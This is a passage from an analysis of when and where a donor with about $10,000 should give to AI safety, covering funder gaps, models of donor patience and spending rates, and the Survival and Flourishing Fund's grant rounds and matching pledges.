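
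Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance and policy grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, sounded less worried about their funding around the end of 2024. Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some of this work, but he thought this should hardly affect anyone's plans. His team also advised other donors, and he said "millions (maybe tens of millions)" were available. After years of searching, the team had found only a few groups that were good enough. Good Ventures also funded work that brought its grantees into contact with Republicans, such as a fellowship programme that places experts in government.

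Habryka disagreed. He thought Muehlhauser's team didn't know most of the people who could do such work, partly because of the funder's earlier choices. Founders who expect a rejection may never write a proposal, so the grantmaker may see a shortage of good projects when the original problem was a lack of money. Habryka also guessed that Good Ventures still accounted for about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Berger put other funders' share at about 15 percent in 2024, but Habryka's measure left out grants those funders would have made anyway.

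Both men could be partly right. If money had been available for several years and founders knew about it, the shortage of good proposals would be strong evidence for Muehlhauser's view. But an offer to find other donors is less reassuring than a known budget to someone about to leave a job. A donor with $10,000 might learn something by paying a capable founder for a month or two to write a proposal, which she could then send to Coefficient Giving. She can't settle the disagreement by funding an established conservative group that other donors already like.

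### Gifts that a large funder can't replace

Under the Federal Election Commission's limits for 2025 and 2026, an individual can give a candidate for US federal office up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Moskovitz has the same limit as the donor in the example, and a candidate would need 100 people giving the maximum to raise $700,000. If the donor is an American citizen or permanent resident, she could give $7,000 of her $10,000 to one candidate and the rest to another.

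Wealthy people can give unlimited amounts to groups that campaign independently of a candidate. This is an imperfect substitute for donating directly to the candidate, since the groups can't plan their spending with the candidate and often pay more for the same television advertisements. Still, a $7,000 donation rarely decides a race, and a candidate who already has thousands of supporters may not need it.

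*Lobbying groups* with 501(c)(4) tax status can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, but donors can't deduct their gifts. Private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying. The law doesn't stop Moskovitz from giving such a group millions of his own money, so the shortage here depends on whether rich people are willing to give. In 2024 he described his own political work as stressful and worried about retribution, and such concerns might hold rich donors back.

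The lost tax deduction makes a lobbying gift more expensive. Suppose a donor can deduct charitable gifts in full and saves 30 cents of tax on each dollar. Giving $10,000 to a charity costs her $7,000, while a lobbying group would receive $7,000 for the same cost. The lobbying group therefore has to do about 43 percent more good per dollar to match the charity. She also has to decide whether to fund lobbying or a candidate before putting the money in a donor-advised fund, because money from such a fund can't go to a candidate and generally can't go to a lobbying group.

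Elections and legislative calendars set the timing for all of these gifts. A donor who was still deciding in December 2026 had missed the midterm elections on 3 November, and her unused contribution limit does not carry over to the next elections. Money that arrives in April can't help a lobbying group hire another staff member before a vote in March. Coefficient Giving's spending rate has little effect on these deadlines.

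Small gifts are less able to secure an organisation's *independence*. An organisation that tests AI companies' products or criticises their plans would lose credibility if most of its funding came from those companies or from foundations that own their shares. Even Coefficient Giving's money raises this concern, because Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune has included shares in Anthropic. A donor with no stake in any AI company can help, but a small gift noticeably changes the share of independent money only at a small group, such as one with a $200,000 budget, where $10,000 is 5 percent of the total.

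### Did the large funder look and decline?

A donor who thinks she has found a gap may have found a project that is short of money because a large funder studied it and thought it was weak. If several funders look at the same project and only the most optimistic one pays, the project will often be worse than that funder believes.

A made-up example shows how much it matters why a project has no funding. Suppose 100 projects have no money from a large funder. The funder's staff haven't read 60 of the proposals, and 20 percent of these are good enough to fund. They have read and declined the other 40, and only 5 percent of those are good enough. A donor who picks at random has a 14 percent chance of finding a good one. Her chance rises to 20 percent if she learns that the staff haven't read the proposal she picked, and falls to 5 percent if she learns that they declined it.

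She can look for signs:

| What she learns | The most likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|
| The group applied months ago and has had no answer, and the funder is hiring in that area | The funder is slow |
| The funder has read the proposal and likes it, but has no money left in this year's budget | The funder is slow |
| The funder's staff recommend the group to other donors | The group is outside the funder's scope |
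| Every group in the area lost its funding at about the same time | The area is outside the funder's scope |
| The funder declined this group but gave more to similar ones | The funder is unconvinced |
| Two or three other funders read the proposal and also declined | The funders are unconvinced |

The easiest way to find out is to ask the group when it applied, to whom, and what each funder replied. Its answer may be incomplete, because funders don't always explain rejections. In 2023, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund generally gave rejected applicants no feedback. Applicants who have to guess the reason will usually prefer to think that the funder was too busy or too cautious. If the grantmaker has time to answer, a short message to them, sent with the group's permission, would be a useful check.

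Real cases often fit more than one row. Lightcone's campus lost its support in 2023, while LessWrong kept its grant. That decision seems to reflect doubt about the campus, though Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy had never seriously considered his other projects, because it turned them down without asking what they would cost. In 2024, the whole organisation fell outside Good Ventures' scope. A donor who knew only about the 2024 decision would have overrated the campus, while knowing only about the 2023 one would have led them to underrate LessWrong.

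An unconvinced funder can also be wrong, as Open Philanthropy later decided it had been about technical safety. Donors who funded this work in the slow years had a specific reason to disagree with Open Philanthropy: AI systems were becoming capable enough to make the research more useful. Without such a reason, a small donor should probably assume that a careful rejection was right.

### Which gaps were still open in late 2026?

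The funding gap in technical safety has mostly closed, at least for established groups. Coefficient Giving now makes single grants larger than everything the tactical fund has ever raised. Good proposals can still wait for a grantmaker to read them, especially those from new or unknown researchers.

The Long-Term Future Fund once served many of them, but it now gives about $3 million a year, a quarter of its 2023 target. It is also reorganising, which may delay its grants. Other programmes have taken over some of this funding. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, began making quick grants to individuals and new projects in 2026 and planned to give about $4 million that year. Habryka has launched Lightcone Commons, which expected to give away $20 million in 2026 and planned four rounds a year. Together they could more than replace the money the Long-Term Future Fund no longer gives,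 though not all of their grants will be small.

Moskovitz and Tallinn are among the first backers of Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz is paying for grants through this programme, although Good Ventures would not support the organisation of the man who runs it. The money will benefit applicants, but it doesn't settle how Lightcone will cover its own costs, so Lightcone may still depend on an appeal to individuals every winter.

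Some of the other exclusions from 2024 lasted little more than a year. On 1 October 2025, a follow-up to *An update from Good Ventures* reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of conservative AI policy groups, and a few smaller subjects such as research on humanity's long-term prospects, case by case. The follow-up played down the change because Open Philanthropy could by then send many such projects to other donors. Longview Philanthropy also has a fund for work on digital minds. A donor who filled these gaps in 2024 helped groups when money was short, but they may need her less now.

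For conservative policy groups, the remaining gap depends on whether Muehlhauser or Habryka was more accurate, and case-by-case decisions still leave a founder unsure which of them was. The limits on campaign gifts will apply again in 2028, and candidates for that year can already raise money. Money independent of Anthropic may become relatively scarcer, because much of the new wealth that could reach AI safety in 2027 comes from Anthropic shares. A group that examines Anthropic's models has good reason to refuse that money.

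## Should a small donor speed up when large funders are slow, and wait when they are fast?

Donors who funded technical safety research in 2024 gave while Open Philanthropy was spending slowly, a year before it sped up. Their experience suggests that a donor with $10,000 should give sooner if large funders are spending too little now, and save the money for later if they will spend too little then.

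Whether a small donor should speed up or wait depends on how large funders' spending compares from one year to the next. Suppose AI safety could make good use of $1.5 billion in 2026 and again in 2028. If large funders give $1 billion in 2026 and $2 billion in 2028, an extra dollar does more good in 2026, and if those amounts are reversed, it does more good in 2028. A slow year is therefore a poor reason to hurry if the next one will be even slower. Because $10,000 is far too little to close a $500 million gap, a donor with that much has no reason to split it between years and should give it all in the year when money is scarcest.

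### Funders who differ in patience

Philip Trammell, an economist at the University of Oxford, studied this choice in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2024). In his model, two donors support the same cause. Each has a fixed sum to give, decides only when to spend it, and earns a known, safe return on whatever is left. The more the two spend together in a year, the less good another dollar does that year. Each knows what the other wants and can see what the other has spent.

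The donors differ in patience. Someone with a rate of time preference of 5 percent counts good done next year as worth about 5 percent less, purely because it comes later. A donor who funded the cause alone would spend a constant share α of the remaining capital each year:

α = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

Here r is the investment return, δ is the rate of time preference, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. When γ is 1, returns are *logarithmic*, which means each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. The share is then δ.

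With two donors, the simplest outcome is much more extreme. The impatient donor pays for everything up to a certain date, and the patient donor pays for everything after it. The patient donor thinks the other is already spending too much in the early years, and so saves. The impatient donor knows that someone else will cover the later years, and so spends even faster. A tiny difference in patience is enough to produce this split. With logarithmic returns, the patient donor takes over after t years:

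t = ln(1 + (B₁δ₁ / B₂δ₂) × e^(δ₂/δ₁ − 1)) / δ₁

B₁ and δ₁ are the impatient donor's budget and rate of time preference, and B₂ and δ₂ are the patient donor's. If the budgets are equal and the rates are 10 and 2 percent, the patient donor takes over after about 12 years. If the patient donor has only $10,000 and the impatient donor has $10 billion, that happens after about 146 years. With the budgets swapped, the impatient donor gives everything away within minutes.

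The example shows that a small donor's decision depends on whether she is more or less patient than the large funder, although 2172 is too late a date to plan a gift to AI safety. A donor who expects transformative AI sooner than the large funder does will act like the impatient one, since her money has less chance of being useful later. People who give to such causes disagree about patience. In a survey of the effective altruism community cited by Trammell, 44 percent of the 377 people who answered a question about it reported no time preference, while 10 percent reported a rate of at least 5 percent a year.

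He also considered the case where donors can't spend more than a fixed share of their capital each year. He mainly had in mind funders who can't borrow against future income, but a shortage of grantmakers has a similar effect. If the limit is so tight that even the patient donor wants the cause to receive money faster, both donors should spend as quickly as they can. Technical safety funding in 2024 fits this description reasonably well, so even a fairly patient donor had reason to give immediately.

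A more patient donor is more willing to wait, even when funding research that pays off later. Trammell points out that the money is going to charity either way, so the donor is choosing between one project today and perhaps two in 20 years. He found that donors still divide the years between them under fairly broad conditions when benefits arrive late, including when the aim is to prevent human extinction, although he showed this only for donors who fix their plans in advance.

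The model also has other outcomes, some of them better for both donors, in which they cooperate because each would punish the other for breaking the arrangement. A person with $10,000 can't make such threats to Coefficient Giving. She also can't know its 2028 budget, which depends on share prices. The model assumes known budgets and safe returns, and this assumption fits AI safety worse than any of its others.

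### How fast should the whole field spend?

In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled how quickly AI safety funders should spend. They treated the funders as a single funder trying to maximize the chance that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) goes well. This funder can buy research (both knowledge and trained researchers) or influence over the people building AI, and any money it keeps grows.

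The user has to supply about 40 numbers. Cook and Corlouer started with $4 billion for AI safety, growing by 20 percent a year at first and closer to 8.5 percent later. They assumed that doubling a year's research spending speeds up the growth of research by only 23 percent. They also assumed that influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. They put the chance of success at 10 percent if AGI had arrived that year.

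The table gives the share of capital that the funder should spend each year up to 2030. The figures in brackets show the improvement over spending 4 percent a year indefinitely.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

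Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent a year. Every rate in the table is higher, but the very high ones all depend on AGI arriving around 2030. When they let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6 percent. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. The results therefore fairly robustly supported spending faster than funders did in 2022, but not as fast as a third of the money each year.

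The economist who had devised the two-donor game raised the main objection. He thought the approach was roughly right for someone who could direct the entire AI safety budget. But a donor who controls only part of it has to consider how the others will react, which may change the answer. He also thought the model contained errors large enough to make its numbers unreliable. For example, the value of saving money for a last-minute effort, once everyone knows AGI is imminent, seemed to depend on whether the user counted in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assumed no such effort, so this error didn't affect them, but he had not yet checked the others.

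Another reader thought spending so much more was plainly a bad idea and tried to work out why. The model assumes an endless supply of projects that get gradually worse, but funders might run out of projects that do any good, or gain a reputation for wasting money.

Several of the inputs are now badly out of date. Sam Bankman-Fried held more than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate, and he lost it about a month after the estimate's date. New money since then has arrived in large lumps, and Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that their smooth growth rate handled these poorly. The pledges of Anthropic's co-founders alone total about 28 times their starting figure, though much of that may go to other causes.

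The 3 percent spending rate has changed most. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 would be a quarter of the model's starting capital and about 10 percent of the assets in Good Ventures' latest available tax filing. These are rough spending rates, but both fall within the model's range of 5 to 35 percent, so the model no longer supports a general claim that large funders are too slow. A donor could still use it to make that claim if she expects AGI around 2030 and thinks it will be hard to make safe.

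### Does a large funder already even out the years?

Vasco Grilo argues that donors shouldn't expect one year to be much better for giving than another. If Open Philanthropy had thought an extra dollar would do more good in 2025 than in 2029, it could have moved money from 2029 to 2025 until the difference disappeared. So anyone who expects the value of its marginal grants to fall over time is claiming that it has planned badly.

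Another commenter replied that Open Philanthropy seemed to have too few staff, especially for technical AI grants, to spend its money sooner, so other donors could do unusually well until it hired more people. Grilo answered that hiring is also a spending decision, and a funder that planned well would already have hired the right number of people. He didn't know whether Open Philanthropy had.

Berger admitted that technical spending had been too slow, so the commenter was fairly clearly right in this case. Even a funder that plans well can end up with unequal years, because it has to recruit and train grantmakers before it knows how many good projects will appear. But Grilo's argument is still a useful check. A donor who believes that this year is special should be able to say what stops Coefficient Giving from seeing the same thing and acting on it. A shortage of staff time is still a plausible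 answer at the end of 2026, although the sixfold rise in Coefficient Giving's commitments makes it less convincing than it was two years ago.

If savings grow by 10.25 percent over two years and there is a 20 percent chance that money will be useless by then, a dollar saved today is worth an expected 1.1025 × 0.8 = 0.882 dollars in 2028. A funder that balanced its spending perfectly between now and 2028 would therefore save until a dollar spent in 2028 did about 13 percent more good than one spent now (1 / 0.882 ≈ 1.13), assuming money was still useful. A small donor would then have no reason to prefer either year.

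### Two illustrations

A donor can use the value formula for partly offset gifts to compare giving now with giving in two years. A dollar is worth (1 − φ)v + φL, where v is the good it does at the donor's project, φ is the share that large funders offset, and L is the value of their last dollar. In both of these invented examples, L is 1, savings earn 5 percent a year (10.25 percent over two years), and there is an 80 percent chance that money will still be useful after two years.

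| | Large funders keep growing | Large funders are generous now and later cut back |
|---|---|---|
| v now | 3 | 1.2 |
| φ now | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Value of a dollar given now** | **2.6** | **1.08** |
| v in two years | 2 | 3 |
| φ in two years | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Value before investment return and risk | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| **Value of a dollar saved for two years** | **1.23** | **2.29** |

If large funders keep growing, they will have paid for many of the best projects by 2028 and will be more likely to offset whatever the donor gives, so giving now is worth more than twice as much as waiting. Giving now would still be better if money were certain to be useful in 2028, or if large funders offset nothing by then. Waiting would be better only if she expected to find a project in 2028 that did almost 6 units of good per dollar, or if her savings grew by more than about 130 percent. The result is more sensitive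 to assumptions about the present. She should wait if today's project does less than about 1.3 units of good per dollar, or if large funders would offset more than 88 percent of a gift made now.

If large funders cut back later, waiting is worth more than twice as much as giving now. This depends mostly on whether the cut produces better opportunities. The donor should give now if the best project in 2028 would do less than about 1.3 units of good per dollar, or if the chance that money will still be useful then is below about 38 percent.

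That last number depends on one's views about AI, and people who have thought hard about it disagree. A biologist posting as ScienceMon (2025) asked *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* Cook replied that he favoured giving faster, because he thought AGI would most likely leave humanity powerless or extinct, and money would probably be of little use even if things went well. Caleb Maresca saw a case for saving. If AI replaces most human labour, capital will earn more while billions of people may need help, and farm animals may still need it too.

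In the same discussion, Jackson Wagner took a position between these views. Unless AI takes control within weeks, he expected a period in which it would be changing the economy quickly but ordinary people could still influence the result. Donors would then know much better what was worth funding, but so would everyone else. This period is the one that matters for a gift to AI safety, and a donor who expects it to include 2028 could reasonably use a figure near 80 percent. Maresca's argument is mainly about other causes.

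### What the 2026 increase does to the next dollar

If returns are logarithmic, the value of a marginal dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments have grown about sixfold since 2024. If its opportunities had stayed the same, its marginal dollar would do about a sixth as much good in 2026 as it did in 2024.

But the opportunities have changed. If the number of equally good areas to fund grows n times while spending grows s times, the value of the marginal dollar is multiplied by n / s. With three times as many opportunities and six times the spending, it falls by half. Coefficient Giving is trying to raise n. Through its Project Tailwind programme, it looks for people who could found ambitious safety organisations, including staff at leading AI companies. It also encourages grantees to ask for more computing power, which lets them run experiments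 they couldn't afford before.

The effect of higher salaries is harder to judge. Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to pay more so that they can compete for skilled people. If this brings in researchers who would otherwise have stayed at an AI company, the field can do more. If it mostly raises the pay of people who already work in safety, the same work costs more and a small donor's $10,000 pays for less of it. Coefficient Giving says that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out, so money that brings in new people, for example through training, should keep its value better than money for an established group with vacancies it can't fill.

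The rise since 2024 affects how much a gift does now, but the choice between now and 2028 depends on what happens next. Using the same return and risk as in the illustrations, and ignoring offsets, waiting is better only if:

n / s > 1 / 0.882 ≈ 1.13

Here n and s measure growth from 2026 to 2028. If opportunities stay the same, total spending has to fall by at least 12 percent before waiting is better. If spending stays the same, opportunities have to grow by more than 13 percent. If spending doubles and opportunities grow by half, a dollar saved until 2028 is worth about a third less than a dollar given today. To justify waiting, the donor therefore needs some reason beyond high spending in 2026 to think that money will be scarcer, relative to good projects, in 2028.

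### Giving before the new money arrives

A May 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy argued that individual donors should give most of their money soon. The author was confident about this, but less sure how large the benefit would be. The essay argued that new funders would mostly expand existing organisations, so someone had to start those organisations first. People also need time to learn the field, and a new group may need years to earn officials' trust.

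The essay also predicted that the new money would arrive slowly. The OpenAI Foundation had promised $25 billion without saying when it would spend it, and Anthropic had not yet announced plans to go public. Anthropic went public sooner than the author seemed to expect, but the prediction may still hold. According to Fortune (2026), most people who suddenly become rich from AI will probably put shares into a donor-advised fund and choose charities later. Coefficient Giving also says it is unclear how much new money will appear, and when.

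When large funders spend slowly, new organisations have time to prepare, which makes early gifts more useful. But the best projects may also still need money in a year's time, so a short delay does less harm. The case for giving early is therefore strongest for projects that need a long time to grow. For example, suppose a donor gives $10,000 to a founder, and the resulting organisation has a 5 percent chance of later receiving $1 million from new donors. If it does 1.2 units of good per dollar with money that would have done 1 unit elsewhere, the expected gain is 0.05 × $1 million × 0.2, or 10,000 units, which adds 1 unit to each dollar she gave.

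That is a substantial bonus for a project that was already producing 2 or 3 units. It is easy to overestimate, though, because the founder might have found the first $10,000 elsewhere. The bonus is probably close to zero for a gift to an established group with a two-year grant.

The midterm elections, one deadline the essay stressed, have already passed. The essay also suggested swaps between donors, in which someone who mainly supports another cause gives to AI safety now, and in return an AI safety donor promises to give to that other cause later. This works only if the first donor trusts the second to keep the promise.

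Waiting a few months reduces a gift's value much less than waiting two years. At the same annual rates of return and risk, a six-month delay reduces it by about 3 percent if the project and the offset share don't change. By mid-2027, a donor could see whether Anthropic's employees have begun to give once they can sell their shares. If an organisation will run out of money in March, though, the loss from delaying a gift to it would be far more than 3 percent.

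### Saving for an intelligence explosion

Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argued for much longer delays. He and his colleague Tom Davidson discussed the idea in Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, which covers research still in progress. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems improve AI, dramatically speeding up progress. MacAskill and Davidson thought that investments chosen in anticipation of one could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times. During the explosion, donors could pay for AI labour instead of waiting for organisations to recruit people, and they might find extraordinary bargains while large institutions were still adapting.

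MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5 percent of their current charitable budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published on 7 August, Carol N (2026) replied that she and her colleagues thought 30 to 50 percent was closer to right.

Her main argument is that many future donors already have their wealth in Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, so their money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the funding. If the same donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, and other donors by then have $1 trillion a year to give, that donor will supply about 1 percent.

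The figures are extreme, since Anthropic's co-founders have pledged only $112 billion in total, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. With logarithmic returns, a gift does good in proportion to its share of total spending. If the donor holds the same kind of stock as everyone else, a tenfold rise multiplies her money and theirs by ten, so her share of spending stays the same. Her share then changes only because new donors join, which makes it smaller. In the first illustration, waiting would be better if her savings grew by more than 130 percent, but only if the large funders' money did not grow along with them.

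Carol N also doubted that donors could learn to give away huge sums quickly without practice, and she objected to leaving the work to AI systems when the purpose was to keep people in control of them. A reader of her essay on Manifund questioned the investment returns, arguing that if such gains were easy to make without much risk, people who believed in them should start a trading firm.

In the comments on the essay, another reader quoted harsher criticism from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that by the time the money had grown, humanity would either have lost already or be doing so well that funding was plentiful. Carol N replied on 17 August that MacAskill has a different goal. He thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in quality, so steering towards the best ones could matter more than preventing extinction. A donor with that view has more reason to save,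 because she may know better what to aim for once the explosion has begun.

Most of the dispute concerns people with far more than $10,000. Even MacAskill thought large donors should fund the good opportunities available now, which he estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Forethought describes the case for waiting as much weaker for small donors. The case is probably weaker because someone with $10,000 can spend it all on the best project she finds, while a billionaire who gives everything away this year has to accept worse and worse projects. A small donor who shares MacAskill's hopes for the long-run future could still save, but she would be relying on an investment return that other donors would probably receive too.

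### Holding money against a later cut

The better argument for waiting is that large funders might cut back. Their money depends heavily on the value of AI companies, and many of the organisations they have expanded, such as Redwood Research and Epoch AI, will need new grants in about 2028 or 2029. When Open Philanthropy came under pressure in 2022, it kept its promises to existing grantees and raised its standards for new grants. If funders cut back again, new applicants and groups whose grants were about to end would probably suffer first, and a donor with savings could help them.

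Nobody can be sure two years ahead that large funders will cut their spending, so the donor has to allow for the chance that they won't. In the second illustration, a dollar saved for two years is worth 2.29 if large funders cut back but only 0.95 if they stay as generous as they are now, compared with 1.08 for a dollar given now. Waiting therefore has the higher expected value if the chance of a cut is above about 10 percent.

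This threshold is low only because today's project does just 1.2 units of good per dollar. If the donor has found one that does 3 units, and large funders would offset only a fifth of her gift, giving now is worth 2.6 units per dollar. Even if a cut were certain, waiting wouldn't be worth it. Saving makes sense mainly for donors who have looked for a good project and found nothing much better than what large funders already support.

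How likely a cut must be before waiting is better also depends on what causes the cut. If it follows a crash in AI companies, safety work may also have become less urgent. If the best project after the cut did 1.5 units per dollar instead of 3, waiting would be better only if the chance of a cut were above about 45 percent. A cut for other reasons, such as Moskovitz and Tuna changing their minds or a dispute over a controversial grant, might leave the work as urgent as before.

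Her savings would also have to hold their value through the crash. If she had put the $10,000 into AI shares and they lost half their value, each dollar she saved would be worth about 1.04 after a funding cut, slightly less than the 1.08 from giving it immediately. A reserve meant for a bad year in AI funding should therefore be in something like cash or short-term government bonds.

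## How do grant rounds and matching offers change the best time to give?

A donor who has decided to give her $10,000 soon, rather than save it for years, still has to choose a month. The best month depends mostly on whether a project will run out of money before a funder decides on its application, and whether someone is offering to match gifts made by a certain date.

### How an SFF round works

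SFF's rounds are slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects each one to take six to eight months, and for its main round in 2026 it published these dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2026 | Applications close |
| 6 May 2026 | Last day to approve a speculation grant that counts for the round |
| May to September 2026 | Recommenders assess the applications |
| September 2026 | SFF announces the recommendations |
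| By the end of December 2026 | Tallinn's money reaches the grantees |

An organisation can apply at any time, but an application that misses the deadline waits for the next round. The same form also serves as a request for a *speculation grant*, which a "speculator" (someone chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser) can approve without waiting for the round. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. A speculation grant also guarantees that the recommenders will consider the application, and more than 95 percent of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had one.

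SFF's recommenders, who are outside evaluators, have to skim every application that has a speculation grant. They then draw a value curve for each project they want to support, showing how much good they expect each further dollar to do. Suppose a recommender thinks the first $100,000 for project A would do 3 units of good per dollar and each dollar after that would do 1.5, while project B would do 2 units per dollar however much it received. If she had $150,000 to allocate, $100,000 would go to A and $50,000 to B.

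Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he wants to rely on each. The software combines all the curves and simulates many ways of dividing the money. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves, and Tallinn can make final adjustments before the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announces the amounts. The process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. In 2025, SFF recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and $1,561,000 of that came from the three recommenders on a single track.

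SFF deducts its own early money, the speculation grant, from an organisation's final award, and if the speculation grant was larger, the organisation keeps the difference. SFF's guide to the 2026 round gives no such rule for money from other donors, so each recommender presumably decides how to treat it. In the example, a recommender who learned that project A had already raised $10,000 might start A's curve $10,000 further along. Project A would then get $90,000 and project B $60,000. The small gift would in effect have paid for work at B, which does 2 units of good per dollar instead of 3. That is still better than adding the $10,000 to a foundation's reserves.

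### Before, during or after the round

A gift made before a round can keep a project running until the decision, but it may reduce the award. The risk is greatest for a group with plenty of savings, because the gift will still be in its account when the recommenders look at its finances. If the group has to spend the gift before the award arrives, the recommenders will have no leftover money to subtract from the award.

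An outside donor can learn very little while the round is under way. The recommenders can change their curves until their last meeting, and the total is also uncertain. For 2025, SFF estimated $10 million to $20 million but recommended $34.33 million, missing its estimate by much more than in its 2023 round. Someone who gave to a project that summer because she expected a small round might have found in the autumn that SFF had funded it. A donor would do better to wait for the announcement unless the project urgently needs money.

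After the round, she can see what each group received and some of what it still lacks. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also published the grants its software would have recommended with a larger budget. Palisade Research would have received another $40,000 if the round had been $5 million larger, and $460,000 if it had been $15 million larger. For METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, the figures were $220,000 and $1,210,000. The figures for the $5 million increase are more useful to a small donor because they show where the recommenders would have put the next few million dollars.

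These lists can go out of date quickly. MIRI's figures were $30,000 and $160,000, but early in 2026 two donors gave it $12.9 million, about 80 times the larger amount. A donor who uses one of these lists should ask the group what has changed since.

### A project with three months of money left

Suppose a part-time researcher spends $2,500 a month and has $7,500 left. A funder will decide on her application in six months and would pay any grant a month later. She will run out of money after three months, so she needs another $10,000 to cover the following four. Without it, she will take another job before the grant could arrive.

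Assume that her project does 3 units of good per dollar and has an even chance of winning $30,000. If she has already left, the funder will spend that money on a project that does 2 units per dollar. A donor who gives her $10,000 pays for four months of work, worth 30,000 units. The gift also preserves her chance of using the award, which is worth another:

0.5 × $30,000 × (3 − 2) = 15,000 units

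The total is 45,000 units, or 4.5 per dollar. This is 50 percent more than an ordinary gift to the same project would achieve.

The bridging gift does the extra 1.5 units only if the project would have closed without it. Suppose a speculator would otherwise have given the researcher $10,000. SFF would have deducted that from her award, so the donor's gift leaves her with $10,000 more to spend later and does at most 3 units per dollar. If large funders then offset two thirds of the gift, and their last dollar does 1 unit, it does only 1.67. If there is an even chance that the researcher would have found other money, and large funders would offset two thirds of the gift in that case, the gift does about 3.1 units per dollar on average, barely more than an ordinary gift that nobody offsets. Before giving, the donor should therefore ask whether the researcher has applied for a speculation grant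 and what she will do if no money comes.

Bridge funding also has to cover the whole gap. If the project cost $10,000 a month, the donor's $10,000 would cover only one of the four unfunded months, and the project would still close, just a little later. She could instead promise the $10,000 on condition that others supply the remaining $30,000.

### SFF's matching pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges in 2025 and kept them for 2026. Its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the rules. The applicant chooses a fundraising target, a deadline and a matching rate, from $0.25 to $4 for each dollar from outside donors. The applicant can also ask for a basic grant that doesn't depend on matching. Tallinn, as the funder, makes the pledge, which is not legally binding but which SFF describes as a strong intention to pay.

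Tallinn matches whatever an organisation has raised by the deadline, even if it misses its target, as long as the matching money comes to at least $10,000 in a quarter. At a rate of $1 for $1, a single gift of $10,000 would meet that minimum. He keeps any matching money the organisation doesn't claim, and can spend it on something else or save it.

Applicants have good reason to accept these conditions, because SFF's software favours groups that do. It compares the good an award would do alone with the good it would do with the outside money it is expected to attract. Suppose a recommender thinks a group's first $100,000 would do 3 units of good per dollar and its next $100,000 would do 2. A standard grant of $100,000 does 300,000 units of good. A matching pledge of the same size, if the group claims all of it, brings in another $100,000, for a total of 500,000 units. The software therefore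 multiplies the recommender's whole value curve for that group by 5/3 (about 1.67), which can shift money to it from groups that don't ask for a match.

In 2025, about $9.7 million, or 28 percent, of the money SFF recommended depended on matching. SFF lists $1,133,000 for Palisade Research: a $205,000 speculation grant and $928,000 in $1-for-$1 matching, with a deadline of 31 March 2026. Palisade Research (2025) told donors that the match covered the full $1,133,000. Both accounts can be right, because SFF also made some speculation grants conditional on matching. Palisade had about seven months of money left in December 2025, so it needed the match mainly to keep operating through the rest of 2026 and to hire.

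SFF's matching pledges cover only money that reaches the organisation after the announcement, so a donor who gives in August to a group that wins a pledge in September misses the match. After the announcement, she may have more time than a December appeal suggests. Only four of the 29 pledges listed for 2025 expired on 31 December, and eleven ran until the end of the following September. She can wait to see whether the group is likely to claim the full amount, but a transfer from a donor-advised fund has to arrive before the deadline.

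### Does a match move money that would have stayed unspent?

A match looks as if it doubles the gift, but someone else might have claimed the same matching money. Let m be the number of dollars the funder adds for each dollar from outside, and q the chance that this money would otherwise have gone unclaimed. As before, v is the good a dollar does at the project, and L is the good the funder's money would do elsewhere. If the funder doesn't offset the gift in any other way, a dollar from the donor is worth:

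v + qm(v − L)

When v is 3, L is 1 and the match is $1 for $1, her dollar is worth 5 units if the match would otherwise have gone unclaimed, and 3 units if other donors would have claimed all of it.

MIRI's match seems closer to the second case. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1,802,437 from about 350 donors, enough to claim the full $1.6 million from SFF. On the morning of 31 December, the last day, MIRI had raised only about $1.2 million, so almost $400,000 of matching money seemed to be unclaimed. By midnight donors had given another $582,427. Without one donor's $10,000, MIRI would probably still have received the whole match. But nobody could be sure of this at the time, and MIRI's first count in January was only just over $1.6 million.

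Later gifts make the December ones look even less decisive. MIRI had hoped to raise $6 million and at first counted a shortfall of about $2.8 million. In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal. If that donor based the amount on the shortfall, an extra $10,000 in December, with or without a match, would have made the later gift smaller. Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. MIRI says the small donors' support was very encouraging, and their enthusiasm may have helped persuade the larger ones, but its finances had changed completely within weeks.

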